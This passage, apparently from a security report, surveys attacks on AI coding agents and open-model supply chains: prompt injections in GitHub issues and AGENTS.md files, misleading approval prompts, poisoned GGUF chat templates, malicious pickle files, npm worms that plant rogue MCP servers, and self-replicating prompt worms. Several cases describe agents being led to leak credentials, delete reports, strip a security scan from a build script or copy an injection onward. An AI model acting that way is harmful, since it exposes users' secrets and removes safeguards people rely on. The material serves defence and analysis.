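If the agent in 0DIN's demonstration had worked in a sandbox, such as a container without the developer's passwords, the attacker would have gained control of the sandbox and little else. Working in a sandbox is less convenient, because an agent may need files, credentials or programs that the sandbox leaves out, and the attacker can use each one the developer adds.

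The AI Now Institute argues that sandboxes are not a sufficient defence, because an attacker who can run code inside one may find a way out. It points to two flaws in Claude Code's sandbox that became public in 2026, CVE-2026-39861 and CVE-2026-25725. But its demonstration stopped after the malicious program ran and did not attempt an escape, so it shows only that an agent can let an attacker into a sandbox. A sandbox still makes the attack harder, because the attacker needs a second flaw to get out.

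Network limits control which addresses an agent can contact. Blocking the lookup in 0DIN's attack would have stopped the malicious command from arriving. But NVIDIA's attack worked with internet access turned off, because the package already contained the instructions and the pull request carried the result out. Strict limits also stop an agent from installing new packages or reading online documentation, so someone has to maintain a list of exceptions.

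Any exception to the restrictions on outgoing data may let an attacker steal data. EchoLeak used a permitted Teams address, and another attack used the channel an agent uses to deliver its work. Techzine's *AI agents on GitHub leak API keys via prompt injection* describes how Aonan Guan and researchers from Johns Hopkins University hid an instruction in a GitHub *issue*, a page where people report problems or request changes. The GitHub Copilot agent, when someone assigned it the issue, collected four credentials and uploaded them with an ordinary code change.

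GitHub tried to prevent this with a filter that withheld sensitive settings from the agent's commands, a scanner for secrets, and a network firewall, but the researchers got past all three. The firewall could not block uploads to GitHub because the agent needed them to submit code. GitHub called the problem a known architectural limitation, paid a $500 reward, and later announced plans to restrict which secrets each task can access and to control outgoing connections more closely.

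None of these demonstrations measured how much a sandbox or firewall reduces the rate or cost of successful attacks, or how many legitimate tasks it prevents the agent from finishing.

### Asking a person to approve each command

In stricter modes, an agent asks the user for permission before it acts. This would have given the user a chance to stop the attacks by 0DIN and the AI Now Institute, but it requires someone to stay at the computer during a long task. People who approve dozens of harmless commands tend to stop reading them, which Anthropic calls "prompt fatigue". Users without security training may not recognise a dangerous command even when they read it carefully.

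In July 2026 the security company Wiz described GhostApproval, a weakness that can make a coding assistant's request for approval misleading. It affected six assistants: Amazon Q Developer, Claude Code, Augment, Cursor, Google Antigravity and Windsurf. IT Brew's *Coding assistants can be tricked by malicious symlinks* explains that the attack relies on a *symbolic link*, a file that only points to another file. A repository can contain a link that looks like a project's settings file but points to the list of keys that can be used to log in to the computer.

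When the agent follows the repository's instructions to edit the supposed settings, it writes the attacker's key to that list. The confirmation box may describe a harmless local edit, and in some cases it appeared only after the agent had made the change, so even an attentive user could not have made an informed decision. Amazon, Cursor and Google rated the weakness as critical or high-severity and fixed it, and there is no evidence that criminals used it, according to ITPro's *Flaws in some of the most popular AI coding tools left developers*.

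An approval box should therefore show the file that will really change. 0DIN similarly recommends that agents reveal what a command will execute. If a command downloads its instructions, the software would have to fetch them first, show them to the user, and then run that exact copy. Otherwise the attacker could change the text between approval and execution.

Automatic approval avoids approval fatigue by letting a classifier decide. The AI Now Institute showed that an attacker can use the same files to deceive the agent and get past the classifier. Such classifiers may still stop many simpler attacks, so letting the agent run everything without them would be worse.

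### Keeping untrusted data away from decisions

A different approach is to assume that the model will sometimes follow hostile text and to limit what that text can affect. Eljan Mahammadli of Polygraf AI argues for this in Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic and OpenAI Security Tools Could Fuel Cyber-Attacks, Researchers Warn*. He agrees with the AI Now researchers that models cannot reliably distinguish data from instructions, but rejects their suggestion that the attack undermines the use of AI for defence. He blames the practice of giving one process untrusted data, the power to run commands and access to a sensitive system, with only a classifier as protection.

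For a security review, a developer could separate these powers by having one agent read the library without being able to run anything. That agent could fill in a fixed form with file names, line numbers and types of weakness. Another program could use the form to choose tests from a list the developer had already approved, and run them in an isolated container. A malicious README might cause the first agent to miss a flaw, but it could not add a command to the list. The developer could no longer ask for anything that depends on following the repository's own instructions, such as "set up this project".

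*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) describes CaMeL, a system from researchers at Google, Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich that applies this idea to office tasks. One model receives only the user's request and writes a short program that fixes the steps in advance. Another model reads the untrusted emails or documents but can't use any tools. If the user asks the assistant to send an agenda to everyone named in some meeting minutes, the program might find the minutes, extract the addresses and send the agenda. An instruction in the minutes to delete the mailbox would have no effect, because the program contains no such step.

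The minutes could still contain a false address. CaMeL therefore records where each piece of data came from and checks it against rules before an action. One rule might forbid sending private files to an address from an untrusted document. On the AgentDojo benchmark, CaMeL completed 77% of tasks with its security guarantees in force, compared with 84% for an agent with no defence. The loss is modest, and the guarantees do not depend on the model recognising an attack. But someone has to write the rules, and a hostile document can still make a summary wrong. Coding is also harder to plan in advance than sending an agenda, because the next step often depends on an error message.

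The AI Now Institute goes further, recommending that safety-critical organisations not let an agent read untrusted data if it can also run arbitrary code or reach sensitive systems. That seems reasonable for a power station or hospital, but it would rule out much of what coding agents do for an ordinary developer. Running the agent in a disposable container without valuable credentials is probably a better compromise for developers.

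## Malicious model files found in public repositories

Claude Code and Codex normally use models that Anthropic and OpenAI run on their own servers. People who prefer an open model have to download it, often from a stranger. Many use Hugging Face, a site where anyone can publish a *repository*, a folder containing a model's weights, settings, instructions and sometimes programs. With some file formats, loading the weights can run a program before the user has typed a question.

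### Pickle files

PyTorch, a widely used library for building neural networks, has long stored models in Python's *pickle* format. A pickle is a series of steps for rebuilding an object in memory, such as "make a table" and "put these numbers in it". A step can also call a Python function. Legitimate files use this to rebuild complicated objects, but an attacker can use it to run an operating-system command. The command runs as soon as the victim loads the file, even if the file contains no working model.

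In 2024 the security company JFrog found roughly 100 uploads on Hugging Face that did something hidden and unwanted when loaded. Most appeared to be harmless proofs of concept by researchers or curious users (l33tdawg, *Hugging Face, the GitHub of AI, hosted code that backdoored user devices*, 2024).

In early 2025 another company, ReversingLabs, found two models that would open a *reverse shell*, a connection through which an attacker can type commands on the victim's computer. The models had apparently been online for more than eight months, according to Help Net Security's *Malicious ML models found on Hugging Face Hub* (2025). Hugging Face's scanner, Picklescan, checks files for functions on a list of dangerous ones. Both files were damaged just after the malicious command, which made the scanner stop with an error and miss it. Python would still have run the command, because it carries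 out each step as it reads the file and would only have reached the damage afterward.

These files were also in a compression format that PyTorch's normal loading function can't open, according to heise online's *Hugging Face*, so anyone who loaded them the usual way would have seen an error message. ReversingLabs thought the files looked like tests of a new method. Hugging Face removed them and improved the scanner.

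In March 2026, a malicious file that used a different kind of packaging got past the scanners. *Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face* (2026) describes a 10.2-kilobyte file presented as a model that would need about 300 megabytes. It contained only a reverse shell. The file was downloaded 108 times in its three days on the site, and every scanner either found no issue or had not finished. Since version 2.6, released in January 2025, PyTorch has by default accepted only the steps needed to rebuild weights, so a current version would probably have refused this file. The number of infected computers may therefore be far below 108.

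### Safetensors and custom loading scripts

The *safetensors* format stores weights without code. The file begins with a list that gives the name, number type, shape and position of each block of weights, and the rest of the file is the numbers themselves. The loading program copies them into memory. It can also check that each block has the right size:

end − start = rows × columns × bytes per weight

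In a safetensors file, the start and end offsets for a matrix of 4,096 × 4,096 weights at two bytes each must differ by exactly 33,554,432 bytes. The format leaves no room for extra data after the weights, according to 黃 in *免費本地AI藏致命木馬*, a Hong Kong news report. But the weights may still contain a backdoor learned in training, and safetensors does not secure the other files in the repository.

One of those files may be a Python loading script, which some developers include because the standard libraries don't support their model's design. Hugging Face's libraries are supposed to run such scripts only if the user turns on the setting "trust_remote_code". In July 2026 the security company Zafran published flaws that bypassed this check in Diffusers, a library for running image generators with roughly seven million downloads a month.

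Diffusers checked for custom code at one point and loaded the code at another, as Infosecurity Magazine's *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard* explains. It fetched a model in two requests, about 0.3 seconds apart in Zafran's tests. If the repository's owner changed the settings between the two, the library ran code that it had never checked. Zafran suggests that the owner of a popular repository could make the change briefly and catch some users by chance. With 10,000 new downloads a day, each attempt would catch an average of 0.035 people:

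(10,000 / 86,400) × 0.3 ≈ 0.035

The attacker would need about 29 attempts per victim, which are easy to automate. Another flaw didn't depend on timing and occurred when the user had not asked for a custom script. A formatting mistake made the library look for a file called None.py, which the check ignored. A further variant skipped the check for models loaded from a local copy.

Zafran reported the first two flaws in March 2026. Hugging Face fixed all the variants in Diffusers 0.38.0, released on 1 May, by moving the check to when the code loads. Storing the weights as safetensors would not have prevented these attacks, because the malicious code was in a separate file.

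### GGUF and the chat template

Programs for running chatbots at home, such as llama.cpp, LM Studio and Ollama, use a format called *GGUF*, which puts the weights, settings and usually the chat template into one file. As with safetensors, the weights cannot call a function.

The template is a small program written in a language called Jinja. If the chat program runs the template without restrictions, the template can run operating-system commands, as JFrog has shown. Chat programs can prevent this by running templates in a sandbox.

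The program that reads the model file may also have flaws. OSV's *CVE-2025-53630* (2025) describes an arithmetic error in llama.cpp that could make the program read or write outside its reserved memory, much like the WebP flaw used against iPhones. The llama.cpp developers have fixed the error.

| Format | Protection | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Pickle | None by itself; current PyTorch restricts loading by default | Commands that run on loading, in older software or with the restriction off |
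| Safetensors | The weights cannot call a function | Backdoors in the weights; scripts and templates in other files |
| Custom loading script | The library asks for the user's consent | Anything the script does; flaws in the consent check |
| GGUF | The weights cannot call a function | Chat templates; data added after the weights; flaws in the program that reads the file |

A template can also do harm even in a perfect sandbox. Each time the user sends a message, the chat program uses the template to combine it with the earlier conversation, labels for each speaker and any standing instructions. Templates often contain conditions, because the layout may change when the model has tools. An attacker can add a condition such as "if the user mentions invoices, tell the model to recommend this website". The user sees the question and the answer but not the combined text sent to the model.

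The effect is much like that of the hidden rules in customised coding assistants, but anyone who has a GGUF file can read its template.

### Pillar's experiment on 18 models

Pillar Security (2025), which sells AI security products, described these poisoned templates in July. It found that an attacker could make a repository's web page show a clean template while the downloaded file contained a different one. Pillar had reported this to Hugging Face and LM Studio in June. Their answers indicated that they did not consider it a direct vulnerability in their platforms, which left users to check the models themselves.

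That first demonstration used a single model. *From Discovery to Large-Scale Validation* (Fogel, 2026) summarises a later test by Pillar and Fujitsu Research of Europe, which ran about 72,000 queries on 18 open models from seven families. One poisoned template contained instructions to give plausible but wrong answers when a trigger phrase appeared, and average accuracy on factual questions fell from 90% to 15%. When asked what Nikola Tesla's father wanted him to become, one model answered "a medical doctor" instead of a priest. Another template made models include a web address chosen by the attacker, which worked more than 90% of the time.

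The researchers measured no change in the models' behaviour when the trigger was absent. They repeated the main tests on four *inference engines* (llama.cpp, Ollama, vLLM and SGLang), the programs that run a model, and the results varied by less than 5%. The poisoned files passed every automated scan on Hugging Face.

The high success rates are not very surprising, because the template puts the attacker's text where the developer has trained the model to expect trusted instructions. Models that scored well on instruction-following tests were also easier to subvert. Better training is therefore unlikely to solve the problem. The experiment shows what a poisoned file can do once somebody runs it, but Fogel did not determine how many were in circulation.

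The researchers also tried a defensive template that removed any speaker labels from the user's text and marked where that text began and ended. Combined with a safety instruction, the template improved refusals of jailbreaks by an average of 12.5% across seven models.

### The November 2026 malware

By November 2026, someone was using poisoned templates to spread malware. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) reported a scan of all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face. The scan found five malicious repositories, about 1.5 per million, which had been downloaded 2,428 times in total.

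Two of the five came from an account called Mir2k and offered working "uncensored" chatbots, meaning models that refuse fewer requests. Each file also had a Windows program attached after the weights. Chat programs stop reading at the end of the weights, so loading the model did not start the attached program. On 26 November the attackers changed the template so that the model began every answer with a command. If the user copied the command into Windows and ran it, it extracted and started the attached program.

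The Russian article *Скачанные нейросети сами предлагают запустить троян* describes downloaded models that prompt users to run a trojan. Chatting alone did not infect the computer. Once running, the trojan could steal saved passwords, record keystrokes, take pictures with the webcam and mine cryptocurrency while the computer was idle. The trick resembles fake security checks that prompt website visitors to paste a command, except that here the request comes from a chatbot the user chose to install.

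The other three models, from an account called timdedid, had no program attached. Their templates contained instructions for coding agents to download and run a script whenever the user's message contained a common phrase. An agent that needed no approval for commands could have done this without the user noticing. Düzgün could not determine what the script did.

The number of infected computers was probably much smaller than the 2,428 downloads, which Düzgün's title calls "victims". The two Mir2k models accounted for 1,946 of those downloads. According to ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026), copies downloaded before 26 November contain the Windows program but not the template that suggests the command. The count ended on 27 November, so many Mir2k users may never have seen the command, and others presumably ignored it. The other 482 downloads were dangerous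 mainly to people who had connected the model to an agent.

KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026) reports that Hugging Face had disabled all five repositories by 29 November, but that an identical copy of one file was still available in Ollama's model library, where its page showed 173 downloads. Removing a repository does not remove copies hosted elsewhere or saved on people's computers.

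### A fake release from OpenAI

An attacker doesn't have to put malicious code in the model file if people will run a script that comes with it. On 7 May 2026 the security company HiddenLayer found a repository called Open-OSS/privacy-filter, which imitated OpenAI's Privacy Filter. Its description was almost identical to the original but added instructions to run a script from the repository. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) explains that the script printed fake training output while it fetched a program that stole passwords, browser sessions and cryptocurrency wallets. The attack worked only on Windows and failed silently on other systems.

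The repository reached first place on Hugging Face's trending models list, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer considers these numbers "almost certainly" inflated. Of the 667 accounts that liked it, 657 had names in one of two patterns that looked automatically generated, such as a first name, a surname and three digits. The likes were probably fake, so the download count is doubtful too, though this does not show how many downloads were real. Downloading the repository did not infect users unless they also ran the script.

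HiddenLayer found six more repositories with a nearly identical script, all uploaded by another account on 24 April. Hugging Face removed the fake Privacy Filter after HiddenLayer reported it.

### Why the scans give no single rate

Two other surveys examined only GGUF models. *Trust at Inference Time*, by James Hodgkinson of the software company Splunk, examined the templates of 156,838 models, collected in January 2026, and found none that seemed malicious. *Canary*, an audit of about 185,000 models, reported 24 malicious templates. Twenty could run commands in a vulnerable chat program, and the other four changed the model's answers under certain conditions.

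Düzgün's scan covered every kind of model, but all five malicious repositories held GGUF files. Faisal (2026), in *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan*, reports 226,310 GGUF repositories, so the scan found about 22 malicious repositories per million of that type.

| Survey | Examined | Reported as malicious | Per million | Likely to miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Düzgün, all formats | 3,273,389 repositories | 5 | 1.5 | Models already removed; methods its rules don't cover |
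| Düzgün, GGUF only | 226,310 repositories | 5 | 22 | The same |
| *Canary* | About 185,000 models | 24 | 130 | Anything outside the template and file structure |
| Hodgkinson | 156,838 models | 0 | 0 | Programs attached after the weights; unusual templates lost in grouping |

The surveys differ on what counts as "malicious". *Canary* calls its 24 templates malicious and claims no false positives, but it also describes its findings as "risk indicators" that do not prove a model is malicious. One of the flagged repositories has "test" in its name, so it may be an experiment. If the 24 were still online in November, Düzgün must have either missed them or excluded them from his count.

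The scans could also miss different things. Hodgkinson downloaded only about the first 20 megabytes of each file, which contain the template, so he could not have found a program attached to the end of a file several gigabytes long. He then reduced the data to about 50 unique templates for inspection. In the same month, Fogel counted about 2,600 models with distinct templates, so Hodgkinson's grouping may have removed some unusual ones.

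All three surveys aimed to cover every model of a particular kind, so sampling error is a minor concern. The larger uncertainty is in the scanner:

actual number = number flagged × p / s

In this formula, p is the share of flagged files that are malicious, and s is the share of malicious files that the scanner flags. Suppose half of *Canary*'s 24 templates were experiments (p = 0.5) and the scanner caught one malicious template in five (s = 0.2). The actual number of malicious templates would then be 24 × 0.5 / 0.2 = 60. Nobody has a good estimate of s, because nobody has a complete list of malicious models to test a scanner against.

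A scan on one day also misses models that have come and gone. On average, the number online equals the number uploaded per year multiplied by how long each one lasts, in years. If attackers uploaded 100 malicious models a year and each lasted three days, like the pickle file of March 2026, a scan would find fewer than one on a typical day:

100 × 3/365 ≈ 0.8

If each malicious file lasted eight months, as the two pickle files found in 2025 apparently did, a scan would find about 67. Faster removal reduces the number a scan finds, even if attackers upload just as many.

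Other counts include things that are not model files. The Next Web (2026) reported in May that there were "hundreds" of malicious models on Hugging Face. TechRadar's *Hugging Face platform hijacked to send out Android malware* describes criminals who used the site to store a malicious phone app. JFrog found 3,501 pages on the site that advertised fake game cheats and led visitors to a password stealer. TechRadar's *Attackers spam Hugging Face and GitHub with thousands of fake game-cheat pages* reports that the same attackers had set up at least 201 model repositories, some empty. Most of this activity occurred on 29 and 30 November, just after Düzgün's scan. Adding those 201 repositories to his five would raise the rate from 1.5 to about 63 per million.

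The figure of 1.5 per million is still useful as a count of the malware that one careful search found on one day, but it is a poor estimate of a user's risk because people do not choose repositories at random. Someone who downloads only from well-known developers probably faces less risk than average, and someone who searches for new "uncensored" models faces more.

### Scanning, signing, pinning and isolation

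A scanner that looks for known dangerous functions will miss any that are not on its list. The security company Checkmarx found several such functions that could run code from a pickle. Allowing only listed steps is safer because anything unfamiliar fails. PyTorch's restricted loading works this way. Simple checks would also help, since a 10-kilobyte file cannot contain a 24-layer language model, and a GGUF file should end where its weights end. Düzgün's free tool, GGUF Radar, looks for attached programs and suspicious templates without running the model, and can write a clean copy of the file.

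Templates are harder to judge automatically because they are supposed to contain conditions and instructions. Fogel recommends comparing a model's template with the developer's original. This would expose an added rule, but Hodgkinson found that many differences had innocent explanations, such as changes to suit another chat program. Someone would therefore have to read the differences, which is practical for a company that uses five models but not for a site that hosts millions.

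A digital *signature* lets the user's software check who published a file and whether anyone has changed it since. It would expose an impostor claiming to be OpenAI if the software had OpenAI's key and rejected unsigned files. But a signature does not show that a file is harmless, and Mir2k could have signed its own models. Also, third parties convert the original weights to make most GGUF files, so the original developer's signature on the weights no longer matches. Fogel suggests that developers sign their templates too. This seems promising because a conversion can keep the template unchanged, so users could check it even if they got the file from someone else.

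Users can also pin a model to one exact version, as marketplaces do with plugins. Users who had pinned an earlier version would not have received the template change of 26 November, though their files would still have contained the inactive Windows program. Pinning should also stop an attacker from changing a model's settings between two requests, as long as both requests specify the same version. Pinning does not protect users if the pinned version was already malicious.

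Running a model in isolation is the best protection against an unknown flaw, because it does not depend on recognising the attack. The user loads the model in a container or virtual machine with no passwords, private files or outgoing connections, so a reverse shell cannot connect to the attacker. Jeremy Powell, the security chief at the software company Sumo Logic, recommends restricting outgoing connections, separating networks and handling credentials carefully. Isolation limits a chatbot less than a coding agent, because a chatbot needs no internet access once the user has downloaded the model.

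Isolating a model in a container cannot correct a false answer caused by a poisoned template. It also would not have protected a Mir2k user who copied the suggested command from the chat and ran it in an ordinary Windows terminal, because the command would have run outside the container.

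## Code and prompts that spread by themselves

The malicious models on Hugging Face could reach only the people who downloaded them. A *worm* copies itself to new victims without further action by its author. Headlines use "AI worm" for several threats. A *package worm* is ordinary program code that spreads through the packages programmers install. A *prompt worm* is text or an image that makes an AI agent pass it on to other agents. An *adaptive worm* is a program that uses a language model to work out how to break into the next computer. So far, only package worms are known to have spread outside laboratories.

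### Packages that republish themselves

Shai-Hulud, which shares its name with the giant sandworms in *Dune*, first appeared in September 2025, according to Akamai's *Mini Shai-Hulud*. It spreads with stolen *publishing tokens*, long passwords that let software publish on npm without a person logging in. (They have nothing to do with the tokens a language model reads.)

The Hacker News' *Mini Shai-Hulud Pushes Malicious AntV npm Packages via Compromised Maintainer Account* (2026) describes the loop in a later version. When a programmer installs an infected package, an installation script starts the worm, which searches the computer for more than 20 kinds of credentials. If it finds an npm token, it checks that the token still works and requests a list of the packages the token's owner maintains. It downloads each one, adds its own code and an installation script, raises the version number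 and publishes the result under the owner's name. To users of those packages, this looks like a normal update from a publisher they trust. When another programmer installs the update, the worm repeats the loop with that person's credentials, and it doesn't need a language model to do so.

The attacks of September and November 2025 hit roughly 800 packages, according to SecurityWeek. Akamai says the November and December versions could also wipe data.

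Each of these waves began with a stolen credential, but Akamai traces another, on 11 May 2026, to a change that an outsider proposed to TanStack, a family of JavaScript packages. The proposal started an automatic job that could write to the project's cache, a store of files that later jobs reuse. The attacker's code stayed there for eight hours, then ran in the normal release process after a maintainer accepted a legitimate change. The worm then took tokens from the build server's memory and exchanged them for permission to publish packages. The infected packages passed a check of their SLSA attestation, a signed record of how a package was built, because the project's own release process had built them.

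This version also left a background program that wiped the victim's home directory if somebody revoked the stolen token, so victims had to remove the program before revoking the token. The worm also added itself to Claude Code's session hooks, which run commands automatically, and to automatic tasks in the code editor VS Code. Both remained after the user uninstalled the package. The worm's source code appeared on GitHub the next day, so anyone could have launched a later wave.

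Another wave in May used the account of a maintainer of AntV, a family of charting tools. The Hacker News reports 639 malicious versions of 323 packages, nearly all published within 22 minutes. One package, echarts-for-react, normally has about 1.1 million downloads a week.

This wave left unusually good evidence about its victims. The worm sent stolen data to the attackers' server and, as a fallback, used the victim's GitHub token to create a public repository containing the data and a marker phrase. More than 2,500 such repositories existed when The Hacker News published its report. The security company StepSecurity treats this as a lower bound on the number of computers and build servers that lost credentials. The true number could be lower, because one stolen token could have created several repositories, or much higher, because victims whose data went only to the attackers' server would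 have left no repository.

The largest wave of 2026 was probably ChainDrop, in August. *ChainDrop Worm Hits 400 npm Packages with Two Billion Monthly Installs* (Muncaster, 2026) reported more than 400 infected packages on 5 August, and *Червь Shai-Hulud добрался до npm* (Antipov, 2026) gave 444 on 16 August. TechRadar's *New ChainDrop worm poisons over 1,300 npm packages* attributes its much higher figure to the security company Aikido. TechRadar may have counted infected versions rather than packages, since one package can have several, but that is a guess.

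The two billion installs a month, or about 2.8 million an hour, are the packages' normal traffic, which includes old, clean versions, so they are not a count of victims. To estimate the number of victims, researchers would need to know how long each malicious version was available and how many installs during that time received it.

Removing the packages doesn't end the threat. *Is Shai-Hulud back?* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Aikido found a known Shai-Hulud payload in four new npm releases after a gap of 111 days. Waiting a few days before accepting a new version gives other people time to discover that it is infected, but it also delays urgent security fixes.

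### A package worm that recruits coding assistants

In February 2026 the security company Socket described a package worm that also interfered with AI assistants. The Hacker News (2026) reports that Socket named the campaign SANDWORM_MODE and that the worm spread using stolen npm and GitHub identities, as Shai-Hulud did. CrowdStrike's *Denying the Worm* (2026) reports 19 malicious packages from two publisher names. According to SecurityWeek, the packages imitated popular programming utilities, cryptocurrency tools and AI coding tools such as Claude Code and OpenClaw.

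Coding assistants can connect to outside tools through a standard called the Model Context Protocol (MCP). A program that offers tools this way is an MCP server, and the assistant's settings list the servers it may use. The SANDWORM_MODE worm added a rogue server to the settings of Claude Code, Cursor, Continue and Windsurf. The server contained a prompt injection designed to make the assistant quietly hand over npm tokens, cloud credentials and SSH keys, which can be used to log in to other computers. The worm also collected access keys for nine language model providers, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Shai-Hulud-Like Worm Targets Developers via npm and AI Tools*.

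OpenAI's argument about NVIDIA's AGENTS.md attack applies here too. The worm was already running on the developer's computer and could probably have read many of these files itself. The assistant may still have helped it, because an assistant that opens a settings file looks less suspicious than an unknown script doing the same, and the rogue server might remain after the developer removes the package. The worm didn't need either advantage to spread, because it used stolen credentials for that. SANDWORM_MODE is therefore a package worm that carries a prompt injection, and the injection doesn't copy itself from one assistant to another.

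npm no longer hosts any of the packages. SC Media reports that Socket could not tell whether Shai-Hulud's authors or a copycat had made them. Nobody appears to have published a count of the victims, and 19 packages is a small number beside the hundreds in the other waves.

### Messages that assistants pass on

In 2024 Cohen, Bitton and Nassi built a prompt worm and called it Morris II, after the worm that disrupted the internet in 1988. Elgan's *Researchers develop malicious AI ‘worm’ targeting generative AI systems* describes the worm's central component as an "adversarial self-replicating prompt", an input that makes a model include the same instructions in its output.

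The target was an email assistant that, like Microsoft 365 Copilot, searches stored messages for relevant passages before it writes a reply. The attacker sends one email containing the prompt, and the assistant stores it. When the assistant later retrieves that email to answer somebody else, the model follows the prompt and adds private data and a copy of the prompt to the reply. The recipient's assistant then stores the reply, and the process can repeat. In another version, the researchers encoded the prompt in an image, which made the assistant forward the message to more addresses.

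The researchers tested the prompts on ChatGPT, Gemini and the open model LLaVA. IBM's *생성형 AI 시스템을 표적으로 삼는 악성 AI '웜'을 개발한 연구진*, a Korean version of Elgan's article, reports that they worked in a controlled environment and did not test any publicly available email assistant. It also reports that they had not found the worm in the wild. OpenAI acknowledged the weakness and said it was making its systems more resistant. These models are now old, and Morris II is mainly useful as proof that a prompt can carry out the whole cycle.

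In *Agent Smith*, Gu, Zheng and colleagues (2024) simulated up to one million agents based on LLaVA-1.5 to study how fast such a cycle could run. Each agent had an album of recently seen pictures. In each round, the simulation paired the agents at random, one to ask and one to answer. The questioner wrote a short plan, retrieved the picture from its album that best matched the plan, and sent it with a question. The answerer then added the picture to its own album.

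The researchers placed one altered picture in one agent's album. They had optimised it to be the best match for almost any plan, because otherwise the agent would not send it. They had also optimised it to make the questioner ask a harmful question and the answerer give a harmful answer. Nearly all of the million agents were infected after 27 to 31 rounds, with no further action by the attacker.

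### When an infection grows and when it dies out

Gu and colleagues describe the spread with an equation much like those used for infectious diseases. Let cₜ be the share of agents that carry the picture at the start of round t. A carrier that asks a question infects a clean answerer with probability β, and any carrier loses the picture during a round with probability γ. Then, for a large number of agents,

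cₜ₊₁ = (1 − γ) · cₜ + ½ · β · cₜ · (1 − cₜ)

The first term is the carriers that keep the picture, and the second is the new infections. The ½ is there because only half the agents answer in any round, and the factor 1 − cₜ because an agent that already carries the picture can't become a new case. While carriers are rare, 1 − cₜ is close to 1, so each round multiplies their number by about

1 + β/2 − γ

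The infection grows if β is greater than 2γ, and the share of carriers then approaches 1 − 2γ/β. If β is 2γ or less, the infection dies out.

Suppose 10,000 of one million agents carry the picture, and β is 0.8. About 5,000 of the carriers ask a question. About 4,950 (99%) of the agents they meet are clean, and 80% of those become infected, which adds about 3,960 new cases. The total number of carriers rises if fewer than 3,960 recover and falls if more do.

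| | Growing case | Dying case |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of infection, β | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Chance of recovery, γ | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Carriers at the start | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Carriers that recover | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| New carriers | 3,960 | 3,960 |
| Carriers after one round | 12,960 | 8,960 |
| Long-run share | 75% | 0% |

In the growing case, more than half the agents would on average carry the picture after about 54 rounds, even if only one of the million started with it. In the dying case, the 10,000 carriers would fall to fewer than one after about 87 rounds.

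The simulated agents became infected faster than this formula allows. Even with β = 1 and γ = 0, the number of carriers grows by at most half per round on average, so one carrier could become at most about 288,000 (1.5³¹) after 31 rounds. The simulation must have differed from the formula, so the formula is better for understanding the threshold than for predicting the speed of infection.

The threshold depends on the strong assumptions that any agent is equally likely to meet any other, that all the agents use the same model, and that the chances of infection and recovery never change. An agent "recovers" only because its album has limited space and drops the oldest picture, and the same picture can then infect it again. Real assistants mostly exchange messages with a small group of people, who may use other models. Altered pictures often fail on models they were not optimised for, which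 would make β much lower than in a population of identical agents.

Because of this threshold, a defence doesn't need to stop every copy. If γ is 0.1, any measure that reduces β from 0.8 to below 0.2 makes the infection die out. Gu and colleagues knew of no practical defence that would do this.

Agents that keep instructions in files may recover more slowly. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) studies prompt worms that survive in the workspaces and configuration files agents load into their prompts. Unlike an album, a file does not drop its oldest contents, so the agent may remain infected until somebody cleans the file. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026), a survey of 36 attacks based on prompt injection, describes AgentHopper, a demonstration that used git repositories to persist and to spread between coding assistants.

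### Self-copying injections found by GPT-Red

Newer models can also copy injections. In July 2026 OpenAI described GPT-Red, a model it trained to attack its other models. GPT-Red sends a prompt, observes the response and tries again, and OpenAI uses the attacks GPT-Red finds to train new models. Cross (2026) reports in *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections* that on 25 September the company disclosed that GPT-Red had found injections that reproduce themselves.

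OpenAI had deliberately looked for prompts that spread by themselves. In addition to its usual goals, GPT-Red had to make the target repeat the injection somewhere other people or agents could read it. *AI版蠕虫攻击现身*, from the Chinese trade site CBINEWS (2026), describes the simplest example. A user asks an assistant to answer an email from a personal trainer's assistant and book a session. The email contains hidden instructions to reply in Spanish and quote the original email in full, supposedly to help a scheduling system. The assistant complies, so its reply carries the same hidden instructions to the next reader.

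Replying in Spanish is harmless, but other examples were not. In one, a user asked an agent to make a spreadsheet from a set of data, and a false system warning in the data led the agent to delete a folder of reports and then copy the attack into a file. In another, the injection made an agent remove a security scan from a build script. A longer attack led an agent through a series of Slack messages until the agent sent messages for the attacker and reposted the injection.

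The email and file examples used research models based on GPT-5.4-mini, and the Slack example used GPT-5.5. All the tools were simulated, and OpenAI reported no sign of such injections outside training and evaluation. Each published example shows one agent copying the injection. To spread as a worm, the injection would need another agent to read that copy, obey it and make its own.

Whether a prompt injection keeps spreading depends on how many new infections each infection causes. Suppose an infected assistant replies to 10 people, 3 of them use an assistant that is vulnerable to the injection, and the injection works 20% of the time. Each infection then causes 0.6 new ones on average (3 × 0.2), and the outbreak soon ends. If the assistant writes to 40 people and the same share have vulnerable assistants, each infection causes 2.4 new ones and the injection can spread widely. The numbers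 are invented, but by this reasoning the greatest danger seems to be in agents that write to many other agents, perhaps within one company where everyone has the same product.

OpenAI has added self-copying to the attacks it uses in training and expects future models to resist it better. Cross also recommends requiring a person to approve bulk messages and checking that anything passed between agents has a fixed structure. These limits seem more dependable than training, because they reduce the number of copies even when a model follows the injected instructions. But a limit on bulk messages would not have stopped the single email reply.

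### A worm that plans its own attacks

The WannaCry worm encrypted files on hundreds of thousands of computers in 2017. Like other traditional worms, it carried a fixed set of attacks, so computers with the right patches were safe from it. In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) tested a worm that devises an attack for each computer it finds. The group, based mainly at the University of Toronto, has not released the worm and left operational details out of its paper.

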